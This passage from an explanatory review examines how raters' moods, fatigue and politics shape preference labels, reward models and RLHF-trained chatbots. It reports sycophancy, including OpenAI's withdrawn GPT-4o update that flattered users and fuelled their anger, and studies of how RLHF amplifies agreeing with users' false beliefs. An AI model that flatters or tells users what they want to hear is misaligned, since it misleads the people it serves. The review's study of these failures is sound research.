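Here n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between judgements within a group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The table shows the resulting uncertainty when each rater labels the same evenly matched pair once and strain shifts the overall preference by 3 points.

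| Correlation within groups | Design effect | Equivalent independent raters | Typical chance error | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3 points |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 48 | 7.2 points | 3 points |
| 0.2 | 40.8 | 25 | 10 points | 3 points |

Correlation between raters widens the uncertainty without changing the average shift, so the 3-point shift would reach the reward model even if strained raters were independent of each other. But correlation would make the shift much harder for a developer to notice. The shift is almost twice the typical chance error among 1,000 independent raters, but less than half the typical chance error when the correlation is 0.1.

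Comparing the groups might not help much either. Suppose all the strained raters belong to one of the five groups, which prefers the comforting answer 65% of the time while the others split evenly. With a correlation of 0.1, a group of 200 typically differs from the overall preference by about 16 points on any one pair, for many reasons. The developer would have to compare the groups over many pairs to notice that the strained group kept leaning the same way.

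### How many labels have to be wrong?

Wu tested how well reward models withstand random errors in preference labels. Wu took 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's public dataset and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10% to 50% of them. Wu trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, both small compared with production models.

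The average score gap between the preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped in the smaller model's training data and 33% in the larger model's. The formula gives roughly similar figures. A pair with a 90% preference has a gap of 2.2, which halves when random swaps reduce the preference to 75%. This happens when about 19% of labels are swapped, compared with 25% for a nearly even pair. The larger model's gap shrank more slowly than the formula predicts, so the formula is only a rough guide for a model trained on one pass through the data.

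Accuracy, a standard check, is the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. It hardly changed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. A preference that drops from 90% to 75% still favours the same answer, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the loss.

A bias that affects only a few per cent of labels can still do harm. Suppose 100 raters split evenly between a comforting answer and a blunt one. If three of them, picked at random, reverse their labels, the expected split is still 50 to 50. But if three who chose the blunt answer switch to the comforting one, the split becomes 53 to 47. The strained raters in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example change only 3% of the labels, far below Wu's 16%, but all in the same direction.

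Accuracy is no better at revealing this kind of error. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, if the test labels come from the same strained raters, they contain the same bias. A reward model that had learned the bias would score slightly higher on the test than one that had not.

Other robustness tests also use errors that favour neither answer overall. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) represents fatigue by replacing some labels with random ones. Its "systematic shift" test doesn't favour either answer overall, because it moves a graded preference one step up or down with equal probability. Such tests can show what happens when tired raters stop paying attention, but not when they start to prefer shorter answers.

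Which labels are corrupted also makes a large difference. In further tests, Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the clear-cut pairs left most of the reward signal intact, whereas swapping the close calls nearly destroyed it. The smaller model changed its preference on 23% of test pairs after the clear-cut pairs were swapped and on 40% after the close calls were.

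This is worrying because mood probably affects close calls most. A rater who slept badly is unlikely to choose a plainly wrong answer, but she might well choose differently between two good ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also describes disagreement in preference data as higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, so errors in real labels are unlikely to be spread evenly.

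Even random labelling errors may bias a reward model. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Random swaps don't favour long answers, but they weaken the evidence about quality, and the model seems to have given length more weight as a result. Fatigue that only made raters careless could therefore still lead a reward model to score long answers higher.

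### What happens when the errors all favour one side?

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed examples containing the formatting they wanted to study from a preference dataset, which left 71,600 pairs. They trained a reward model on these pairs and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list. The model preferred the list version in 51% of them. The researchers then added training pairs in which the answer with a list was always labeled as better.

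Adding about 100 pairs, equal to 0.14% of the dataset, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%. Adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%, and adding 1.4% raised it to 79.5%. A few hundred one-sided labels had a large effect, and most of it came from the first hundred.

These numbers would not carry over directly to mood. The original data had no lists left in them, so no other labels contradicted the added pairs. In the example with strained raters, 47% of labels would still favour the blunt answer. The experiment shows how quickly a reward model learns a preference when all the relevant labels agree, which is much easier than learning one from a 53 to 47 split.

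A weak preference among raters can still make a reward model very consistent. Raters who prefer comforting answers 53% of the time often disagree with each other, but a reward model that has learned this preference exactly will score the comforting answer 0.12 higher whenever the two answers are otherwise equal. If we count only which answer scores higher, the comforting one will win all of these comparisons.

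The same effect makes the results of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) harder to interpret. The study examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train four public reward models. When only one answer was structured, for example as a list, it won 65.5% of the time. On test pairs that differed mainly in structure, the reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time. A reward model that reproduced the 65.5% rate perfectly could also prefer the structured answer that often, so the higher figure doesn't establish that the models amplified the preference in their training data.

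Their results for jargon are stronger evidence that reward models exaggerate a preference in the labels. In the training sample, answers with jargon beat answers without it only 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges more than half the time. However, a language model had rewritten the test answers to exaggerate the jargon, so people may have disliked it more there than in ordinary answers.

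### From scores to the model's answers

Training the language model can enlarge a lean the reward model has learned. In the ideal case, a change in the gap between two answers' scores multiplies the odds of writing one rather than the other by exp(change/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the change is 0.12 and λ is 0.1, the odds change by a factor of about 3.3. A model that was equally likely to write the comforting answer or the blunt one would then write the comforting answer 77% of the time, although raters preferred it only 53% of the time. With a λ of 1, the model would match the raters at 53%.

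A λ of 0.1 is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues used it for DPO. For PPO, a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage, they started at 0.01, which would give a factor of more than 160,000. These factors are not forecasts, because real training stops well short of the ideal case and reward models score on different scales.

Training magnifies real differences in quality too. With a λ of 0.1, a three-to-one majority for one answer multiplies the odds in its favour by about 59,000, so a lean that multiplies the odds against it by 3.3 makes no practical difference. The lean matters when the answers are otherwise almost equally good. Such cases may be common, since a language model can usually give the same advice in a warmer or cooler tone.

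The starting model matters as well. For any behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training changes its frequency by:

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is how often the starting model shows the behaviour. The terms m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/λ) over answers with and without the behaviour, and Z is the average over all answers. The change in how often the behaviour appears is small if the starting model almost always or almost never shows it. Multiplying the odds of a comforting answer by 3.3 raises the share of such answers from 50% to 77%, but from 1% to only about 3%.

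The change may not go in the direction that most labels favor. Suppose raters compare each of ten equally common comforting answers to a prompt with the same blunt answer. Nine of them win 60% of the time, while the tenth is so inappropriate that it wins only 1% of the time. The comforting answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.09 below the blunt answer's because the tenth answer's very low score outweighs the small leads of the other nine. Weak optimization would therefore make comforting answers slightly rarer, but strong optimization would make them more common because the nine good ones would dominate.

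Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. For each prompt containing a user's false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more answers, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less often on the others.

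Unsurprisingly, selecting for a score produces more of whatever raises it, although the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model. The experiment also can't show that raters' preferences caused the gap, because it started with finished reward models.

Zhang and colleagues traced a bias from altered labels to a trained language model. They used DPO with four reward models, three of which were trained on the one-sided pairs. All four resulting language models used more lists and bold text than the starting model, even the one whose reward model was trained without one-sided pairs. The bias grew when the language model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. One round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single large batch with 60,000, and later rounds added more. If a bias from raters' moods grew the same way, the number of training rounds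 could matter more than the number of prompts.

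## Do raters' politics reach the trained models?

Raters' politics can affect a trained model's answers. In two experiments, copies of the same language models answered differently after researchers trained them on feedback from different political groups. In one experiment, people rated single answers on a scale, and in the other, a program simulated the raters, so neither used ordinary preference labels. Both used DPO, which trains the language model without a separate reward model, so the results don't show whether raters' politics change a reward model's scores.

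Researchers have also found that many existing models lean left. Raters' politics are one of several possible causes, and the lean alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

### Training on liberal or conservative ratings

Ali and colleagues used their participants' ratings of answers about gender to train seven open language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and another on conservatives'. Both groups rated answers from the same pool and contributed the same number of ratings, so the copies differed mainly in whose judgements they learned from.

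DPO needs pairs of answers, but the participants rated answers one at a time, so the researchers paired the answers and treated the higher-rated one as preferred. Each participant rated five answers drawn at random from about 1,760, so few would have rated two answers to the same prompt. Most pairs probably combine ratings from different people, and some may show only that one person rated more generously than the other.

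After the training, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each model's answers showed emotional awareness. It judged that they did about 5 percentage points more often for copies trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives' ratings. The published estimate and p-value are consistent with a difference of about 1 to 9 points. The two sets of copies did not differ detectably in toxicity, which the ratings hadn't covered.

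The effect could run in this direction even though conservatives had rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals had. As with a good mood, generosity toward every answer doesn't change which one a rater prefers. But if conservatives were especially generous toward blunt answers, warm answers would win less often in their pairs, and the model would learn less warmth from their ratings.

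The AI judge also makes the result harder to interpret. If GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness are closer to liberals' than to conservatives', a model that learned exactly what conservatives wanted would still get a lower score. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the judge 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether conservatives in general would agree with it. The experiment supports the claim that the two groups' ratings led to different behaviour more strongly than the claim that liberal feedback led to better behaviour. Having liberals and conservatives compare the trained models' answers would be a fairer test.

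The sample of conservatives was also small. Only 208 of the 1,095 participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative, so the conservative copies learned from at most 1,040 ratings. Similar results across the seven models suggest that the effect doesn't depend on one model's design, but all seven learned from the same people, so a new sample of conservatives might produce a different effect.

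All seven models were "uncensored", meaning they had few or no safety restrictions on their answers. A model with stronger safety training might change less in response to the same ratings.

### A stress test with simulated partisans

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested a much sharper political contrast in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained two copies of each of three open models, one on feedback from simulated raters who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on feedback from the reverse mix.

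The simulated raters' opinions came from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys that includes how Democrats and Republicans answered. For each of 500 questions that divided the parties, the untrained model wrote eight responses, each choosing one of the listed options. The researchers then drew 50 simulated raters, each of whom preferred a response with the option most popular in their party and rejected one with the least popular option.

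The researchers tested the copies on 160 other questions that divided the parties. They repeated the whole process five times for each model. The table shows how often, on average, the two copies chose different answers in the main experiment and in a comparison with weaker training.

| Model | Main experiment | Weaker training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |
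| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

To see whether the differences followed party lines, the researchers scored each answer by taking the share of Democrats who had chosen it in the surveys and subtracting the share of Republicans. In all five runs for all three models, the copy with mostly Democratic raters chose answers with a higher average score. If the direction were random, a given model would have about a 3% chance of going the expected way in all five runs.

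The average political difference was much smaller than the percentages in the table might suggest. Törnberg and colleagues derive a measure of how strongly the models responded, which implies an average gap of about 2 to 5 points between the copies in the main experiment. If Qwen's copies differed on 41% of questions, and each time one chose an answer with a 10-point Democratic lean and the other chose one with a 10-point Republican lean, the average gap would be about 8 points. The implied gap is smaller, so many of the differences must have been between answers with similar support in both parties, or have gone the opposite way.

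Some differences may also come from randomness in training. The main experiment can't rule this out because no two copies were trained on the same mix of raters. In a related test of a smaller model, two copies trained on raters drawn from the whole population still differed on 3.8% of questions. This suggests randomness plays a fairly small part, but the researchers ran the test only once.

### Does the effect spread to other subjects?

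A model might learn Democratic or Republican positions only on the subjects its raters had judged. For each of four broad subjects, such as foreign policy, Törnberg and colleagues checked this by removing every question on the subject from the training data and then testing the copies on that subject alone.

Qwen's copies still differed on 39.8% of questions on average, or 33.7% with a differently worded prompt. The copy trained on ratings from mostly Democratic raters still gave more Democratic answers in every run. Depending on the prompt, about two-thirds to more than four-fifths of the original political gap remained. For this model at least, raters who judged answers about taxes and immigration could have changed its answers about foreign policy.

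The other two models showed less of this. Mistral's copies differed consistently along party lines mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies often gave different answers, but the political direction varied with the subject and the prompt. Some of these tests were very small. The one on foreign policy had only eight questions.

### How much does the strength of training matter?

The weaker training used the same feedback but went through it once instead of twice and made smaller adjustments. After this training, Qwen's copies differed on about 5 of the 160 questions and Mistral's on about 6. A developer's training settings could therefore determine whether raters' politics have a large or barely visible effect.

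More feedback from the same mix of raters also increased the difference. In a smaller version of Qwen, it rose from 20.6% of questions with 10 simulated raters per question to 32.9% with 50. This is consistent with a systematic shift, which extra labels don't average away. But five times as many labels also meant about five times as much training, so the test can't show which of them caused the increase.

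### Why the simulation exaggerates

Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90/10 split as a stress test, not an estimate of how politically one-sided real feedback is. The simulated raters also agreed with each other far more than real partisans do.

Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would choose answer A over answer B. If 90% of real raters were Democrats, A would win 54% of the time. In the simulation, every Democrat chooses A and every Republican chooses B, so A wins 90% of the time. That makes the gap between the answers 2.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale instead of 0.16. The simulation can also hide a difference between the parties. If 80% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans preferred A, every simulated rater would choose A.

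People also don't necessarily want a language model to repeat their own opinions. In Hall's research on political slant, Democrats and Republicans both rated unslanted answers highest for quality. The simulated raters couldn't choose a response that set out both sides, because every response was limited to one of the survey options.

These choices make the effect easier to detect, but we can infer little about commercial models from the 12% to 41% range. The experiment shows that one-sided feedback can push a model in a predictable political direction. Ali and colleagues' experiment is closer to real training because it used real people, but it measured emotional awareness instead of political positions.

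### Do existing reward models lean left?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements they had GPT-3.5 write. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was widest in the largest model, but the models also had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

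They then trained 12 reward models on true and false statements instead of human preferences. The statements came from four datasets, including one of science questions and one of facts from Wikipedia. They removed the few political examples they found, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. Eleven of the 12 models still scored left-leaning statements higher.

They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared certain words, such as "not". A basic model trained only on short word sequences reproduced the lean for one dataset but not for the other three, so wording probably doesn't explain most of the lean.

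These 12 models were trained on labels of which statements were true, not which answers raters liked. A reward model can therefore lean left even when raters' political preferences are not used directly in its training.

The lean also depended on the topic. It was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes both kinds of reward model favoured right-leaning statements. Training on scientific facts might lead a model to favour a left-leaning statement about climate change because it is closer to the scientific consensus, but it is less clear why such training would have the same effect for unions. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

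Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a different pattern in seven public reward models, including the one that had leaned furthest left in the earlier study. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers to 493 survey questions into percentages, then compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, and matched people with more extreme political views relatively poorly. The models ranked the political parties in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.83.

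The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Fulay and colleagues measured which side's statements scored higher, while Elle measured whose spread of opinions the scores resembled. If a reward model gives two options equal scores, they convert to 50% each. A group that splits 55 to 45 will then appear to match the model better than a group that splits 90 to 10, regardless of which option each group prefers. If people with extreme views agree with each other more than other people do, this could explain part of the ranking.

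The conversion also depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. If two models prefer the same option, a score gap of 0.2 in one becomes a 55–45 split, while a gap of 2 in the other becomes 88–12. A reward model could therefore resemble a divided group on Elle's measure and still consistently score left-leaning statements slightly higher.

### Leans from before the preference labels

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model may inherit preferences from that model's training text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten leading public reward models, some based on Meta's Llama models and the others on Google's Gemma models.

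The researchers gave the reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every one-word answer in its vocabulary. The Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "family". One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. Variations of "Freedom" scored highest in the Llama-based model, and variations of "Love" scored highest in the Gemma-based one.

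Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the original Llama and Gemma models before any reward training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models from each with identical data and settings. Raters can't be the source of this difference, because both models were trained on the same labels.

Love and freedom aren't party positions, so the study doesn't show that reward models inherit political leans in the same way. But it does make this more plausible, especially for subjects the preference data rarely covers.

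*The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that all the language models it tested leaned left on the Political Compass, a widely used online questionnaire. It suggests that the models learned from similar, politically tilted online text, but it did not test this explanation. The models might also lean the same way because their developers use similar guidelines or recruit similar raters.

Other research suggests that internet text isn't the only source of the left lean, and that later training adds to it. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which models trained to follow instructions leaned further left than the base models they came from. According to Fulay and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that base models leaned more to the right at first and moved left after further training. That training includes example answers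 and developers' guidelines as well as raters' preferences, so these comparisons don't isolate the raters' effect.

### Written guidelines

Guidelines could give a model a political lean even if the raters were politically balanced. If a developer tells raters to reject any answer that generalises about immigrants, conservatives and liberals who follow the rule will make the same choice, and the reward model will learn the rule instead of the raters' politics. Some of the hate speech labellers in Hettiachchi and colleagues' study followed guidelines in this way.

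*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that models trained to follow human values will inevitably lean left. If so, the raters' own politics would matter less. But the paper also cites research in which models leaned left on some topics and right on others, and an explanation based on values would have to account for both.

Researchers could easily test the effect of guidelines by having the same raters judge comparable pairs under two sets of instructions, then training a reward model on each set of labels. Because the raters would be the same people, their party loyalties could not explain a difference between the two reward models.

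### Does the test itself create a lean?

Much of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from political questionnaires, but a chatbot's answers can depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of 500 survey questions that divided the parties.

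When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", the range fell to between 14% and 43%. When it began "As a progressive Democrat", the range rose only to between 85% and 93%. The second shift may have been smaller partly because the models started closer to the Democratic end and had less room to move left.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models treat an unidentified person who gives them a questionnaire as a researcher who expects left-leaning answers. When they asked the models which answer the person wanted, the models named the one more popular with Democrats 75% of the time. When they asked the models to describe the person, 94% of responses mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

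The researchers acknowledge that these responses aren't reliable evidence of how a model chose its answers. Their other tests suggest that the model's assumption that a researcher is asking explains only part of the lean. When the prompt described the person as an ordinary American or a retiree, answers moved right less than a tenth as far as they did for a conservative Republican. Most of the lean therefore seems to remain when the person asking is neither an academic nor openly conservative.

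Evidence that doesn't rely on questionnaires also suggests that models lean left. In research by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, both Democrats and Republicans judged many models' answers to be left-leaning. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) also cites a comparison of text from language models with the language of members of the US Congress, which found the models' text more similar to that of Democrats.

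It is less plausible that the reward models' lean comes from adapting to the person asking, because Fulay and colleagues gave them political statements to score with no information about who was asking. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the statements and may have expressed one side's views better than the other's, which could have skewed the scores.

Raters' politics could also affect a model without giving it an overall lean. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on an equal mix of Democratic and Republican feedback, with each example stating the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of questions, compared with 3% to 4% for Qwen. A questionnaire that didn't mention the user's party would miss this difference. The researchers trained each model only once, so the gap between the models may be partly due to chance.

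### Why a lean doesn't reveal the raters' politics

A reward model can favor left-leaning answers by the same amount for different reasons. Suppose it scores them 0.4 higher than right-leaning ones, which corresponds to a 60% preference. This could happen if 60% of the raters were Democrats and everyone chose their own side. It could also happen if the raters were evenly divided between the parties, but 60% of each party chose the left-leaning answers because they were more accurate or better written. The gap could even come from the original language model, with no political answers in the preference data.

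The size of a political lean is also hard to interpret. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models can favour a feature such as jargon more than people do, so a strong lean might come from a weak preference among raters. A reward model might also show no lean because its raters were mostly conservative and their labels cancelled a left lean in the original model.

A chatbot's political lean is even weaker evidence of its raters' politics, because the chatbot can lean when the reward model does not. If a language model writes the left-leaning of two answers 60% of the time before training, and the reward model scores both answers equally, then in the ideal case the language model will still write the left-leaning one 60% of the time after training.

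Researchers could separate the raters' influence from the original model's by varying both. They could ask Democrats and Republicans to judge the same pairs of answers under the same guidelines, then use each group's labels to train reward models based on Llama and Gemma. The table uses made-up score gaps in favour of left-leaning answers to show what they might find.

| Original model | Democratic raters | Republican raters |
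|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In this example, switching the raters changes the gap by 0.2, and switching the original model changes it by 0.3. All four reward models lean left, including the two trained only on Republicans' ratings. To check whether the 0.2 reflects party rather than chance, the researchers would also need to train reward models on separate samples of raters from the same party and see how much the models' scores differ.

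## Do users' moods and politics enter through everyday feedback?

Users' moods and politics could affect everyday feedback more easily than paid ratings, because users decide when to vote and which chatbot to use. The evidence is mostly indirect. OpenAI has said that thumbs-up data probably helped make a version of ChatGPT too flattering, and an experiment found that Americans' party affiliation predicts which chatbot they choose. But no published study appears to show that users' moods or politics changed a commercial model through their votes.

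### Who presses the button?

A paid rater judges the answers a developer assigns, while a user judges an answer to her own question. The user knows better than a stranger what she wanted, but her mood may be connected with the question. Someone who asks how to dispute a bill, for example, is probably already annoyed. A developer can assign prompts to paid raters at random, so that irritable raters don't get all the billing questions, but can't do this with users.

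Users also rarely vote. *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sampled conversations with AI assistants, or 0.16%. The same sample contained 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones, so probably many more users were dissatisfied than clicked dislike. Some may not have seen the button. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 products that ask for feedback and found that the tools were often hard to find and the wording was often unclear. The paper suggests that user feedback may be more representative than feedback from trained annotators, but this depends on whether the people who vote resemble those who don't.

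Selective voting can bias the result even if every vote is sincere. Suppose 1,000 people see a warm answer, another 1,000 see a blunt one, and 80% of each group like their answer. The warm answer makes satisfied users more likely to vote.

| Answer | Liked it and voted | Disliked it and voted | Thumbs-up share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 24 of 800 (3%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 80% |
| Blunt | 8 of 800 (1%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 57% |

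The warm answer looks much better, although people liked both equally.

Selective voting does less harm if it affects every answer equally. If satisfied users always voted a third as often as dissatisfied ones, the odds that a vote was a thumbs-up would fall to a third of their true value for every answer, and the better-liked answer would still rank higher. Mood could change that ranking by making people more likely to vote on one kind of answer. A lonely user might press thumbs-up to thank a chatbot for a warm answer, but not vote on an equally useful blunt one.

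### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded there was a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

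OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

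Changing the weights can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one even if users vote as before. Suppose the primary signal scores the honest answer 1 point above the flattering one, while users' votes put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the votes have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.7 points (0.9 − 0.2). If the primary signal has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.6).

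OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, so it went ahead with the release. Such trials measure users' approval through thumbs-up votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they are unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to seek too much approval, just as test labels from strained raters can't reveal a bias caused by strain.

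The episode is good evidence that developers use everyday votes in training and that those votes can reward agreement. It is less clear how much the votes mattered, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

The GPT‑4o episode provides little evidence about mood. People may like agreement whether they are cheerful or upset, and OpenAI did not report how users felt when they voted. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce the influence of a passing mood, but a lasting wish for approval could affect long-term satisfaction too.

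### Do angry users rate chatbots differently?

The best evidence on users' emotions comes from customer service. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 461,689 conversations between a phone company's customers and its chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon face and a list of likes and dislikes. Customers rated only 7.5% of the conversations, giving an average of 2.16 stars out of five.

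The researchers measured anger by counting angry words, and used how often customers called the chatbot by name as a sign that they were treating it as human. Among angry customers, those who treated it as more human were less satisfied. This could partly reflect the chatbot's failures, since a bad conversation can make a customer angry. The researchers therefore ran four experiments, including one that varied both the customer's anger and how human the chatbot seemed. Angry people were again less satisfied with the humanlike version, but people who weren't angry were no less satisfied with it.

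Crolic and colleagues attribute this to expectations. People expect more of a humanlike chatbot, and angry people react more harshly when it disappoints them. The penalty disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem or when people expected less of it beforehand.

This kind of mood effect could matter for a reward model because anger lowered ratings of one style more than another. A developer with many angry users might conclude that people dislike humanlike chatbots in general. But the participants rated whole encounters with service chatbots, not pairs of answers from a modern language model.

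An older study, *Viola* (2021), found no correlation between users' ratings of their conversations with a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa and their feelings, which software estimated from their speech. This was true even when the analysis included only the last few turns or the most extreme moments. One of the estimates was meant to capture frustration with Alexa itself, which ought to predict a low rating, so the software may have measured feelings poorly, or the ratings may have been too noisy to show a connection.

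Developers could infer satisfaction from what users write next instead of relying on votes, but users' temperament may then affect who counts as dissatisfied. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) infers satisfaction from programmers' messages to an AI assistant. Its guidelines classify "This is useless" as dissatisfied, but a new error message pasted without comment as "cannot judge". If two programmers receive equally bad code, perhaps only the one who loses her temper will be counted as dissatisfied.

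### Rain and online reviews

Online reviews are a useful comparison because reviewers, like chatbot users, choose whether to give feedback. Brandes and Dover (2022), in *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, matched 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with the weather at customers' homes and hotels. On rainy days, people wrote 6.5% more reviews and rated hotels 0.1 points lower.

The change of a tenth of a point was 59% of the gap in average scores between four-star and five-star hotels, so that gap must have been only about 0.17 points. As with the hourly shifts in Bing's scores, a change that small could mislead a developer who tested two similar chatbots at different times.

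Brandes and Dover suggest that rain lowers scores by worsening people's moods, and also gives people more time to write reviews. The extra reviewers alone are unlikely to explain the lower scores. If rain had only added 6.5% more reviewers, those extra reviewers would have had to score hotels about 1.6 points lower than everyone else to bring the average down by 0.1. But rain may also have changed who else wrote reviews, and the researchers inferred mood from the wording of the reviews instead of asking the reviewers.

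Other studies find lower ratings in bad weather. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, in *How rainy-day blues affect customers’ evaluation behavior*, found that reviewers gave lower ratings in rainy weather and put less into their written reviews, whereas the hotel reviews were longer and more detailed. Pacific Standard's *Does That Restaurant Rate 4 Stars?* describes an analysis of 1.1 million American restaurant reviews in which ratings were lower on days with rain or snow.

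According to Ohio State University, the odds of a very negative comment rather than a very positive one at 32 Florida restaurants were 2.9 times as high on rainy days as on dry days. Rain can make the meal itself worse, for example by soaking customers on their way in, but two online studies by the same team linked unpleasant weather to bad moods, and bad moods to less favourable views of restaurants.

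These results are hard to reconcile with the large surveys in which weather barely affected life satisfaction. Selection may explain some of the difference, because reviewers chose when to write, while the surveys asked everyone the same question. No one has measured an effect of the weather on votes about chatbots.

### Do Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots?

The feedback a chatbot receives could lean politically if one party's supporters used it more. However, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that nearly equal shares of Republicans (49%) and Democrats (50%) use chatbots at all, counting independents who lean toward each party.

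Democrats and Republicans differ in which AI systems they choose. Törnberg and colleagues draw on a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw the systems' names or neutral labels, and whether they saw political or general-knowledge material first. Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

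In 71% of cases, participants returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random among four. The published estimates imply a rate of about 77% when the models' names were shown and 65% when they were not, so brand loyalty seems to explain only a small part of this tendency. People may also have gone back because the answers were good.

These differences would not make a chatbot's audience very one-sided. If two equally popular chatbots divided the supporters of two equally large parties between them, a 10-point gap would make one chatbot's audience 55% Republican and 45% Democratic. A 20-point gap would make it 60–40, still far from the 90–10 split that Törnberg and colleagues used to train their partisan copies.

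Feedback could be more politically lopsided than a chatbot's audience if one party's supporters rate responses more often. If 60% of users were Republicans and 40% were Democrats, and the Republicans rated responses twice as often, 75% of the ratings would come from Republicans.

Behaviour outside the laboratory shows a similar pattern. *@Grok Is This True?* examined 1.67 million fact-checking requests to the AI systems Grok or Perplexity on the social network X. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. The political make-up of X's users can't explain this difference, because people used both systems there. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew which model had written them, but not to Perplexity's.

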